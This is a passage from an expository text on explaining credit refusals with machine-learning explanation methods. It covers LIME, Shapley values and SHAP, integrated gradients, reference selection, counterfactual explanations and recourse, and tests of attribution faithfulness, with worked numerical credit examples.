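| 10% (approved applicant) | 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 90% | 0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 10% | 1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 90% (refused applicant) | 1 | 0.1 | 52% |

The gap between the two applicants is 2.1, and each method has to divide it between utilization and the new account.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the behavior of a complicated one around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) designed it to work with any model, since it only requires running the model and recording the outputs.

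LIME first describes the case in terms of components that a person can recognize, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off components at random, and runs the model on each copy. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model with a limited number of components, choosing coefficients that make this sum as small as possible:

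sum over copies of weight × (model's output − linear model's output)²

The coefficients are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees.

A LIME explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave a large weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

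In the credit example, if a switched-off feature takes the approved applicant's value and each change divides a copy's weight by three, a linear fit to the four rows of the table gives 2.35 to utilization and 0.25 to the new account. These add up to 2.60, more than the actual gap of 2.1, which can happen because LIME doesn't force the coefficients to sum to the gap. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random sampling is another source of uncertainty.

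If LIME uses only copies very close to the refused applicant, it finds the coefficients that apply in her region, 4 for utilization and 0.5 for new accounts. Multiplying them by the differences between the two applicants gives 3.7, which is even further from 2.1. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) rejected LIME because a refused applicant and an approved one may be far apart, and a straight line that fits the model near one may not fit it near the other.

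### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a gain among players who had produced it together. When the method is applied to credit decisions, the features are the players. It starts with an approved applicant's values, switches them one at a time to a refused applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the output. Each feature's share is the average change it produces over every possible order of switching.

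If utilization switches first, it adds 1.6 and the new account then adds 0.5. If the account switches first, it subtracts 0.5 and utilization then adds 2.6. The Shapley values are the averages, 2.1 for utilization and 0 for the account. They add up exactly to the gap, but the account's zero is the average of two opposite effects. Without the new account, the refused applicant's risk would be 40% instead of 52%, but a letter based on these shares would not mention the account.

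With M features, the general formula is

share of feature i = sum over sets S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the refused applicant's values. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

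The shares always add up to the gap. With a fixed reference, a feature the model doesn't use gets zero, and two features with identical roles and values get equal shares. If a model is the sum of several others, as boosted trees are, its shares are the sums of theirs. For a linear formula, each share is the coefficient times the feature's difference from the reference. The method would therefore reproduce the original 1.24, 0.70 and 0.60 if applied to the three-term formula for the woman with the $4,600 balance.

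An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features, which means 1,024 combinations for ten features and more than a million for twenty. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) along with faster approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's regression but gives a combination with k features present the weight

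(M − 1) ÷ [number of combinations with k features × k × (M − k)]

With 20 features, a combination with one feature present has a weight of 0.05, while a combination with ten has a weight of about 0.000001. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, so the linear model must match the original model exactly in those two cases. With these weights, the regression returns Shapley values.

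Another approximation, Deep SHAP, works backwards through a network one layer at a time, which is faster but can make the shares depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a product of three features, all 1 for the explained case and 0 for the reference. Each feature should get a third. If the network multiplies the first two before bringing in the third, Deep SHAP gives them a quarter each and the third feature a half.

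### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. Networks are already trained using gradients, so explanations based on them take little computation, but the gradient at a single point can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though that input accounts for the entire rise.

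Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the reference to the explained case, changing all the features together, and averages the gradients along the way:

share of feature i = (case's value − reference's value) × average gradient for feature i along the line

In the credit example, unit A switches on 38% of the way along the line. The gradient for utilization is 0 before that point and 4 after it, so it averages 2.48. Multiplying this average by the difference of 0.8 gives utilization a share of 1.98. The gradient for new accounts changes from −0.5 to +0.5 at the same point, so it averages 0.12.

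| Method | Utilization | New account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | 2.35 | 0.25 | 2.60 |
| Shapley values | 2.10 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.98 | 0.12 | 2.10 |

A program approximates the average with 20 to 300 points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the shares roughly add up to the gap and using more points if they do not. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same shares, even if their weights differ. The method does not work for trees, because their outputs jump instead of changing smoothly.

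Neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients provide the only correct way to divide a score. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 for the explained case and both 0 for the reference. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase of 1 to the first input, because only that input limits the output. The Shapley method assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

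Some researchers turned to mathematical requirements, or axioms, because the practical tests they considered could not separate a method's mistakes from the model's. But Sundararajan and Najmi show that only Shapley values with a fixed reference satisfy one list of reasonable axioms, while only integrated gradients satisfies a slightly different list. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original argument that integrated gradients is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of axioms that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients satisfies. A lender still has to decide which axioms are appropriate for explaining a refusal in a letter.

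### What it means to remove a feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so every method that compares outputs with and without a feature "removes" the feature by replacing its value with something else.

The simplest method takes the replacement values from a single reference, as in the examples above. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley. Some users set every feature of the reference to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In a credit file, for example, zero is an excellent value for late payments but a poor one for months of credit history.

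The interventional, or marginal, version draws replacement values from many people, ignoring the applicant's other features. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), using several references is the same as calculating each feature's share against each reference and averaging the results.

The conditional version averages only over people who match the applicant on the features that remain. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, but they also allowed a shortcut that treats the features as independent, and this assumption turns the calculation into the interventional version. Two lenders that both say they use SHAP may therefore be calculating different quantities.

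Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds for a late payment and does not use late fees. One applicant in ten has paid late, and those same applicants, and no others, have been charged a late fee. Someone who paid late scores 1.8 above average. The interventional version attributes all 1.8 to the late payment. The conditional version attributes 0.9 to each feature, because knowing about the fee is equivalent to knowing about the late payment.

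A US lender that used the conditional version could therefore tell an applicant that she was refused partly because of a fee the model had ignored. This would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors actually scored. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault when they applied the conditional version to a linear model of diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero shares. The conditional version is also unreliable when data are sparse. If nobody else shares any of an applicant's exact values, every feature identifies her completely, so all of them get equal shares.

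The conditional version does avoid impossible applicants. The interventional version would run the model on applicants with a late payment and no fee. The training data contains no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless. Treating the payment and the fee as one factor avoids both problems.

### From shares to a refusal letter

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, turned these ideas into a procedure for choosing principal reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent. The lender first groups closely related features into factors. It then chooses an approved reference, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the gap in log-odds among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares. With two factors, the share of the first is

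½ × [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½ × [f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

In each pair of brackets, D marks a factor with the declined applicant's values and A marks one with the approved reference's values.

The procedure was tested on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features, using a neural network in which some features could only raise or only lower the risk. The lender would refuse anyone with a risk above 25%. The reference was a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a risk of 1.6%. The table gives each feature's share for two refused applicants.

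| Factor | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Late and overdue payments | 0 | 4.476 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Utilization | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Total gap | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's letter would list the length of her credit history, then her inquiries. The second applicant's would list late and overdue payments, then the length of credit history.

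Grouping improved the second letter considerably. Without it, the four largest shares were for accounts 30 days late, the amount overdue, the length of credit history and accounts 60 days late, so three of the four reasons would have described much the same problem. Grouping also raised the share for length of credit history from 1.565 to 1.785, even though that factor still contained only one feature. Because the choice of groups affects the shares, a lender should define the groups before it looks at individual cases.

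The choice of reference is harder to defend. The first applicant was only 0.22 above the cutoff in log-odds, but the procedure divided a gap of 3.24. Most of that gap separates comfortably approved people from barely approved ones, so it has little to do with why she was refused. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference, and they discuss medians and the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues for a reference close to the cutoff.

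Nair and colleagues also object to models whose output jumps, including scorecards with bands. The scores of two applicants on either side of a band's edge differ by the same amount however close their feature values are, and Nair and colleagues argue that no lender could rationalize this to an applicant. This seems too strong, because the banded feature is still the true reason for the lost points and the fault is in the scoring rule.

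### When two factors matter only together

Shapley values split a joint effect equally between two interacting factors, so a short list of the top factors can omit both. In an example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the record. The short history and high utilization are each credited with 2, so a list of the top two factors includes neither.

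| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the omitted factors would help the applicant most. If her high utilization came from a mistyped credit limit, the notice would give her no reason to check that limit.

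Ranking factors by the last column can also fail. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for one applicant. Improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for each, and the notice could omit the entire cause of the refusal. Shapley values would give each factor 2.

US law does not settle how to treat joint effects. Shapley values are a good basis for a notice if the principal reasons are the factors responsible for the largest parts of the gap, but a worse one if the notice should point the applicant to the errors and changes that matter most. A cautious lender could calculate both columns and report any factor that ranks high in either, even if that meant giving more than four reasons.

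### How the reference group changes the leading reason

Many people narrowly pass the cutoff, so a reference close to it can be built from different groups of them. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, these were people whose log-odds of default were at most 0.3 below the cutoff. The reference was either 50 of them picked at random or the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted each person into the same leaf as the applicant.

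One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The table shows how the two groups of references changed the reasons given for her refusal.

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| References with an account 30 or more days past due | 54% | 100% |
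| Share for delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share for revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share for age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used as much of their credit limits as the applicant did but had paid more reliably, so delinquency was the leading reason. The similar references had all paid late too but used much less of their limits, so revolving credit became the leading reason. Neither her record nor the model changed, and both sets of shares account for the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large.

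With the random references, her second reason would be the age of her credit file, which would baffle someone with a 24-year-old account. The share correctly describes the model, because the simulation is designed to count a young file in an applicant's favor when utilization is high. But if the letter did not mention the direction of the effect, she would probably assume that the lender wanted an even longer history.

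The choice of references affected the leading reason more than errors in the model did. Changing the references changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula and keeping the same references changed it for only about 7%. A lender that carefully validates its model but accepts its software's default references may be neglecting the more important decision.

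Even with a well-chosen group of references, an attribution may not be specific enough to determine the exact wording of a letter. The "revolving credit" factor combines the limit, the balance and utilization, so its attribution does not distinguish high utilization from a high balance or a low limit. This applicant's balance was about twice the average among similar references, whose limits were close to hers, which suggests that utilization is the right description.

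### Conditional weight of evidence

An attribution explains a gap between scores. A credit analyst may also want to know how much a feature reveals about the risk of default once the rest of the file is known. Sudjianto and Burakov call this quantity conditional weight of evidence:

conditional WoE = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given the record without the feature

Suppose applicants with the same payment history, file age and other details have a 10% risk of default, and learning one applicant's utilization raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the conditional WoE is ln 2.25, or 0.81. A positive value here means higher risk, the reverse of the sign convention in the scorecard example.

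A feature's information value can depend heavily on the rest of the record. In the simulation, installment debt had an information value of 0.68 by itself but only 0.01 once the other features were known, because those features already contained nearly all the same information.

Conditional WoE describes the risk in a population and uses no approved reference, whereas attribution describes what a particular model did. For the applicant whose leading reason changed, the true conditional WoE was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, whichever references the lender used. Conditional WoE values need not add up to any particular total. For example, if a file contains two copies of the same late-payment flag, each has a conditional WoE of zero because the other copy already provides the information.

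Measuring it requires a second estimate of risk that leaves out the feature. The most accurate method in the simulation was to train a new model to predict the full model's probabilities from the remaining features. Its typical errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.18, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for a new model trained on actual defaults.

A lender should not cite conditional WoE in a refusal letter as the reason for the decision, and Sudjianto and Burakov say explicitly that it is not a reason. A feature could carry a lot of information about default even though the lender's model gave it no weight. The measure is more useful to an analyst or validator checking whether a heavily weighted feature adds any information to the rest of the file.

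### Attribution to pixels and single transactions

The same arithmetic works for pixels or the codes in a transaction history, but a correct share for a single pixel or code, such as the code for "Tuesday", may be useless as a reason. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if each weight is visible. Suppose a network detects a slow rise in spending across 81 transactions, which adds 2 to the log-odds. If the shares were equal, each transaction would get about 0.025, too little to be worth mentioning.

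Attributions are sometimes easier to interpret for images than for a list of supermarket and fuel purchases, because a person can see what neighboring pixels form. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The largest shares fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. An eye specialist can judge whether the lesion is a sensible basis for the grade.

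A lender can make the result easier to read by grouping transactions into categories, such as cash advances or gambling, and dividing the score gap among them. LIME similarly groups pixels into patches. The lender then has to decide what the transaction history would look like without a given category. If it deletes the cash advances but keeps the purchases they paid for, it may create a history that no customer could have, and the network's output for it may be unreliable.

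Some patterns do not belong to any group of features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches of the image on and off cannot explain the label, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Gradual financial stress may be similar, since it consists of the order and timing of many ordinary payments. A letter could describe it only with a measure such as the fall in a customer's average balance over six months. Attributing the score to individual transactions does not provide such a measure. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses.

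## Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

A list of attributions can show a refused applicant which features counted most against her, but not how much any of them would have had to change for the lender to approve her. A counterfactual explanation gives that amount. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

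### The search for the nearest approval

Training a network keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's features, looking for the altered applicant x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered applicant, y′ is the score she needs, and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the required score, and the second penalizes distance from the real applicant. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. It also restarts from several random points, because a search can settle on a poor solution. The solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

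Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |x − x′| ÷ MAD

A feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by the MAD puts months of credit history and percentages of a credit limit on a common scale.

The choice of distance can change which features a counterfactual alters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances and race limited to its two valid codes, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD distance, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. It also changed the race of the two Black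 students in the sample, which showed that the network relied on race. A counterfactual that doesn't change race doesn't show that race had no effect, because it reveals only some of what a decision depends on.

As its title suggests, the paper's main claim is that people can use a counterfactual explanation without understanding the inside of the model. This is true of checking the explanation, since anyone who can run the model can enter the altered values and see whether the decision changes. Attributions have no test that simple. Finding a counterfactual can be much harder, particularly for boosted trees, which lack the gradients that Wachter and colleagues' method uses.

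### One refusal, several valid answers

The three-term formula gave the woman with the $4,600 card balance log-odds of default of −0.70. The lender's 20% cutoff corresponds to −1.39, so her log-odds would have to fall by 0.69. Paying off $1,750 would be enough, because it would reduce her utilization from 92% of her limit to 57%. An oldest account of 83 months instead of 14 would also be enough, as would 70% utilization together with an oldest account of 39 months.

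Suppose the MAD is 25 percentage points for utilization and 40 months for account age. The table gives the distance to each counterfactual under three measures. The last column is for a lender whose customers vary more in account age, with a MAD of 80 months.

| Change | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes | Sum of changes, MAD of 80 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization to 57% | **1.40** | 1.96 | 1.40 |
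| Oldest account to 83 months | 1.73 | 2.98 | **0.86** |
| Utilization to 70%, account to 39 months | 1.51 | **1.17** | 1.19 |

The two measures give different answers. Adding up the changes favors changing only the feature that lowers the risk most per unit of distance. Squaring them first gives large changes disproportionate weight, so it favors changing both features a little.

The third column differs from the first only because the lender has different customers, which doesn't affect how hard it is for this woman to pay off $1,750. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan make the same objection in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for the applicant.

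Late payments need a different scale because more than half of borrowers usually have none, which makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) zero and the distance infinite. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation when the MAD is zero.

### Changes a person can make

Later researchers restricted the search to useful answers. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish plausible changes, which result in a realistic applicant profile, from feasible ones, which the person could carry out. An 83-month-old account is plausible, but this woman would have to wait almost six years to have one.

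Plausibility is hardest to guarantee for raw data. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that nearly the same search produces adversarial examples, in which changes too small to notice make a network mislabel an image. They doubted that counterfactuals were yet reliable for images. A network that reads transactions may have the same weakness, since the nearest approved history might differ from the real one only in the weekday of one purchase.

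Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) dealt with feasibility in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things under her control. For linear models, their program finds the easiest permitted change that would alter the decision, usually in under a tenth of a second, or proves that none exists. It can also list several options that involve different features, so that applicants can choose.

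They used it to measure how much recourse a model allows. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, strengthening a setting that makes the model use fewer features had little effect on accuracy. But it raised the median change people needed in at least one feature from 20 to 39 percentiles, and left some with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which people cannot change. On another dataset, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median change young adults needed from 14 to 66 percentiles.

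A permitted change can still be bad advice. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. The model had probably learned a coefficient with the wrong sign.

Changing one feature can also change others. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. A search that changes one feature at a time would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and together these are enough for approval. Side effects can also hurt an applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who changes jobs to earn more and is refused again because the move reset his length of employment.

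If the woman with the $4,600 balance waits a year, her late payment will drop out of the 12-month count and her oldest account will be 26 months old. These two changes lower her log-odds to −1.42, a risk of 19.5%, and she gets the loan without paying off any of her balance. She could not have learned this from any of the three counterfactuals in the table.

Wachter and colleagues left out causal effects because accurate causal models are difficult to build. They also wanted people to use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and a typing error in one field does not affect the others. The simple method is therefore better suited to finding a mistyped credit limit than to planning what to change over the next year.

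*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users state their own restrictions. The tool works on decision trees, in which each path to a leaf amounts to a set of inequalities. It pairs the paths that lead to the applicant's outcome with those that lead to the other outcome, adds the user's conditions, and discards any combination whose conditions cannot all be true. Suppose a tree refuses anyone whose two features add up to less than 5, and an applicant has a 2 for each. If she cannot change the first, the second must be at least 3 for the tree to accept her.

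REASONX can therefore return a range instead of a single point. It also accepts partial descriptions, such as any applicant aged 20 or over, and can search for several answers that are close to the applicant but different from each other. To explain a network or boosted trees, the user must first fit a decision tree that imitates the model. The answers are reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the model, so a lender should run each suggested change through the real model before offering it to an applicant.

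### Whether a counterfactual can be a principal reason

Suppose another applicant uses 30% of her limit, has three late payments, and has held an account for 24 months. The three-term formula puts her risk at 30%. If we measure distance as in the first column of the table and treat past late payments as unchangeable, the nearest approval has her using 2% of her limit. That counterfactual is valid, but a typical approved applicant also uses 30%, so utilization contributes nothing to the gap between them. Her late payments contribute 1.80 and the age of her account contributes 0.60.

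A letter that gave her card balance as the reason would name the one feature on which she matches the people who get loans. It would also violate Regulation B by omitting the late payments. A valid counterfactual proves that the model used a feature, but not that the feature was a main cause of the refusal.

Barocas and colleagues think the two kinds of explanation have different purposes. Principal reasons justify a decision, so features that nobody can change may be the most important to disclose. A search for easy changes could hide that a decision depended largely on race, and even lead the applicant to believe that the outcome had been under her control. They also note that neither of the regulation's two example methods uses the cutoff itself. Of the 1976 Senate report's two aims, educating consumers favors counterfactuals, but exposing discrimination does not.

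Changing the main reason for a refusal is sometimes enough to reverse it. For the woman with the $4,600 balance, utilization is the largest part of the gap, and lowering it would be enough by itself. A lender has to calculate both the reasons and the changes to know whether they match. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of possible changes to the adverse action notice, though they acknowledge that such changes do not reflect the principal reasons. Adding this list seems the best use of counterfactuals in credit.

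The lender would still have considerable discretion over which changes to list. Barocas and colleagues warn that it could list the change that leads to its most profitable interest rate and omit those that would get the applicant a cheaper loan. Listing every possible change would remove that discretion, but might reveal the model to competitors.

### How often the advice fails

Applicants need time to act on advice, and lenders retrain their models in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how much advice still works after a model changes. They trained five networks on FICO's home equity data and made 200 altered versions of each, for example by resampling the training data, changing the random seed or using a different design. The table shows what share of the advice that worked on the original network also worked on the altered ones, averaged over all the alterations. The last column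 gives the average change per feature, in MADs.

| Method | Advice that still worked | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| Nearest neighbor | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |

Nearly half of the original method's advice failed, even though the alterations were modest. Resampling the data, the most disruptive alteration, changed only about 5% of predictions on average across the study's four datasets. The advice is fragile because it is designed to bring an applicant just to the cutoff, where a small shift in the model can reverse the decision.

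RobX avoids this by looking for a point well inside the approved region, but the changes it recommends are more than twice as large. On a breast cancer dataset, only 58.5% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid, although the method appears to offer durable advice with small changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test boosted trees or exclude changes that people cannot make, so the figures for a working lender could be quite different.

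According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the stated change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. The lender would then bear the risk of retraining, which is reasonable because the lender decides when to retrain.

Advice can also change when the applicant's own data change slightly. Under the three-term formula, if the first woman had used 87% of her limit, removing her late payment would reduce her risk to 19.8% and she would be approved. If she had used 88%, removing it would reduce her risk only to 20.1%, which is too high for approval. A $50 difference in her balance therefore determines whether "one fewer late payment" is a valid explanation.

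Few people carry out advice exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, derived the chance of failure for logistic regression when the errors follow a bell curve:

chance of failure = 1 − Φ(margin ÷ spread)

The margin is how far the target lies beyond the cutoff, in log-odds, and the spread is the standard deviation in the log-odds due to the errors. A target exactly at the cutoff has no margin, so the advice fails half the time. Suppose the woman's utilization typically ends up about 5 points above or below her target, which gives a spread of 0.10. To cut the chance of failure to 10%, she would need a margin of 0.13 and a target of about 51%, so she would have to pay off roughly $320 more than the minimum. Pawelczyk and colleagues would let applicants choose this chance of failure.

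*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) considers advice that people carry out imperfectly over several steps. On German credit data, as the errors grew, its measure of failure rose from 0.55 to 0.78 for the method of Wachter and colleagues and from 0.20 to 0.33 for the most robust method in the comparison.

Counterfactual explanations can also be manipulated.

### What people make of counterfactuals

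There is little direct evidence that counterfactuals are easier to understand than attributions, though they are supposed to be easy. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared the two in a study of AI-assisted loan decisions. Participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). Eight called the feature-based explanations helpful, and six called the counterfactuals helpful. But the participants were judging loans, not applying for them, and a refused applicant might care more about what to do next.

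The distance measures also differ from people's judgments of which changes are easy. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) includes a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications. Its results support measuring how difficult a change is for each person, instead of using a single formula for everyone.

Applicants may read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old who is advised to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also work and that the advice will still apply when she is 34, but with a complex model either assumption may be false. Günther and colleagues prove that, in a precise mathematical sense, a counterfactual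 carries no information about a model's general behavior unless it holds over some range of values around the applicant or around the suggested change.

Günther and colleagues therefore want lenders to state those ranges on a card that accompanies the explanation. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice is valid only if the applicant does not open a checking account. An applicant who was not told this condition might well open both accounts.

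## What tests of post-hoc explanations have found

A lender can check a counterfactual by running the altered application through its model. Attributions are harder to check, because nobody knows the correct way to divide a complicated model's score among its features. Researchers have therefore tested them indirectly, by scrambling networks to see whether the explanations change, comparing methods with each other, and altering the highest-ranked features to see how far the score moves.

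### Scrambling the network

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, with the largest shares shown as the brightest pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network memorized the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, but a network trained this way does no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in either test.

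When all the network's weights were random, maps based on plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they had randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, so an analyst judging by eye could easily have taken it for a real explanation. The ranking of pixels by the size of their shares was also still similar, but many shares had changed sign. When the researchers took the signs into account, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Signs matter in lending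 because a refusal letter should list only features that raised the applicant's risk.

Later researchers found faults in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the network has to respond to one of several objects in a picture. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise scores extremely well because one noisy map does not resemble another. They also pointed out that some similarity is legitimate. If the lower layers of a network ignore a patch of grass, randomizing the upper layers cannot recover it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomization. When they blurred parts of each image and checked whether the output fell as the maps implied, guided backpropagation did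 much better than plain or integrated gradients.

A lender could run the random-weight test on the software it uses to select reasons. If the reasons stayed the same after the model's weights were randomized, they would probably have little to do with what the model had learned. Passing the test would prove little, because software that picked reasons at random would also pass.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

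Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from SHAP or integrated gradients. They asked whether one can determine from a feature's attribution if increasing the feature would raise or lower the output, and if small changes in the feature would affect the output at all.

Suppose two models use only utilization, and a lender compares an applicant at 90% with a reference at 30%. In both models her log-odds of default are 2 higher than the reference's, so utilization gets a share of 2. In model A, the log-odds rise steadily from 30% to 90%. In model B, they rise by 3 from 30% to 80%, then fall steadily by 1 from 80% to 90%. If she cut her utilization to 85%, her log-odds would fall by 0.17 in model A and rise by 0.5 in model B. The share of 2 is correct for both models, so she can't tell from it which one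 the lender uses.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the reference. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

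The proof also needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, with some of the reference values lying outside the range in question. And the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with a bent line elsewhere, as moderately large ReLU networks are. Any rule that answers either question from the attribution alone then satisfies

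specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability that it reports no effect when there is none. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem concerns guarantees across all such models, so an attribution may still be informative about a particular network. It does not apply to linear formulas, whose behavior most methods recover correctly, or to plain gradients, which reliably show the effect of a small enough change. A lender can also avoid the problem by restricting its model. If training forces predicted risk to rise with utilization, model B is impossible. Nair and colleagues imposed this kind of constraint on some features of their network.

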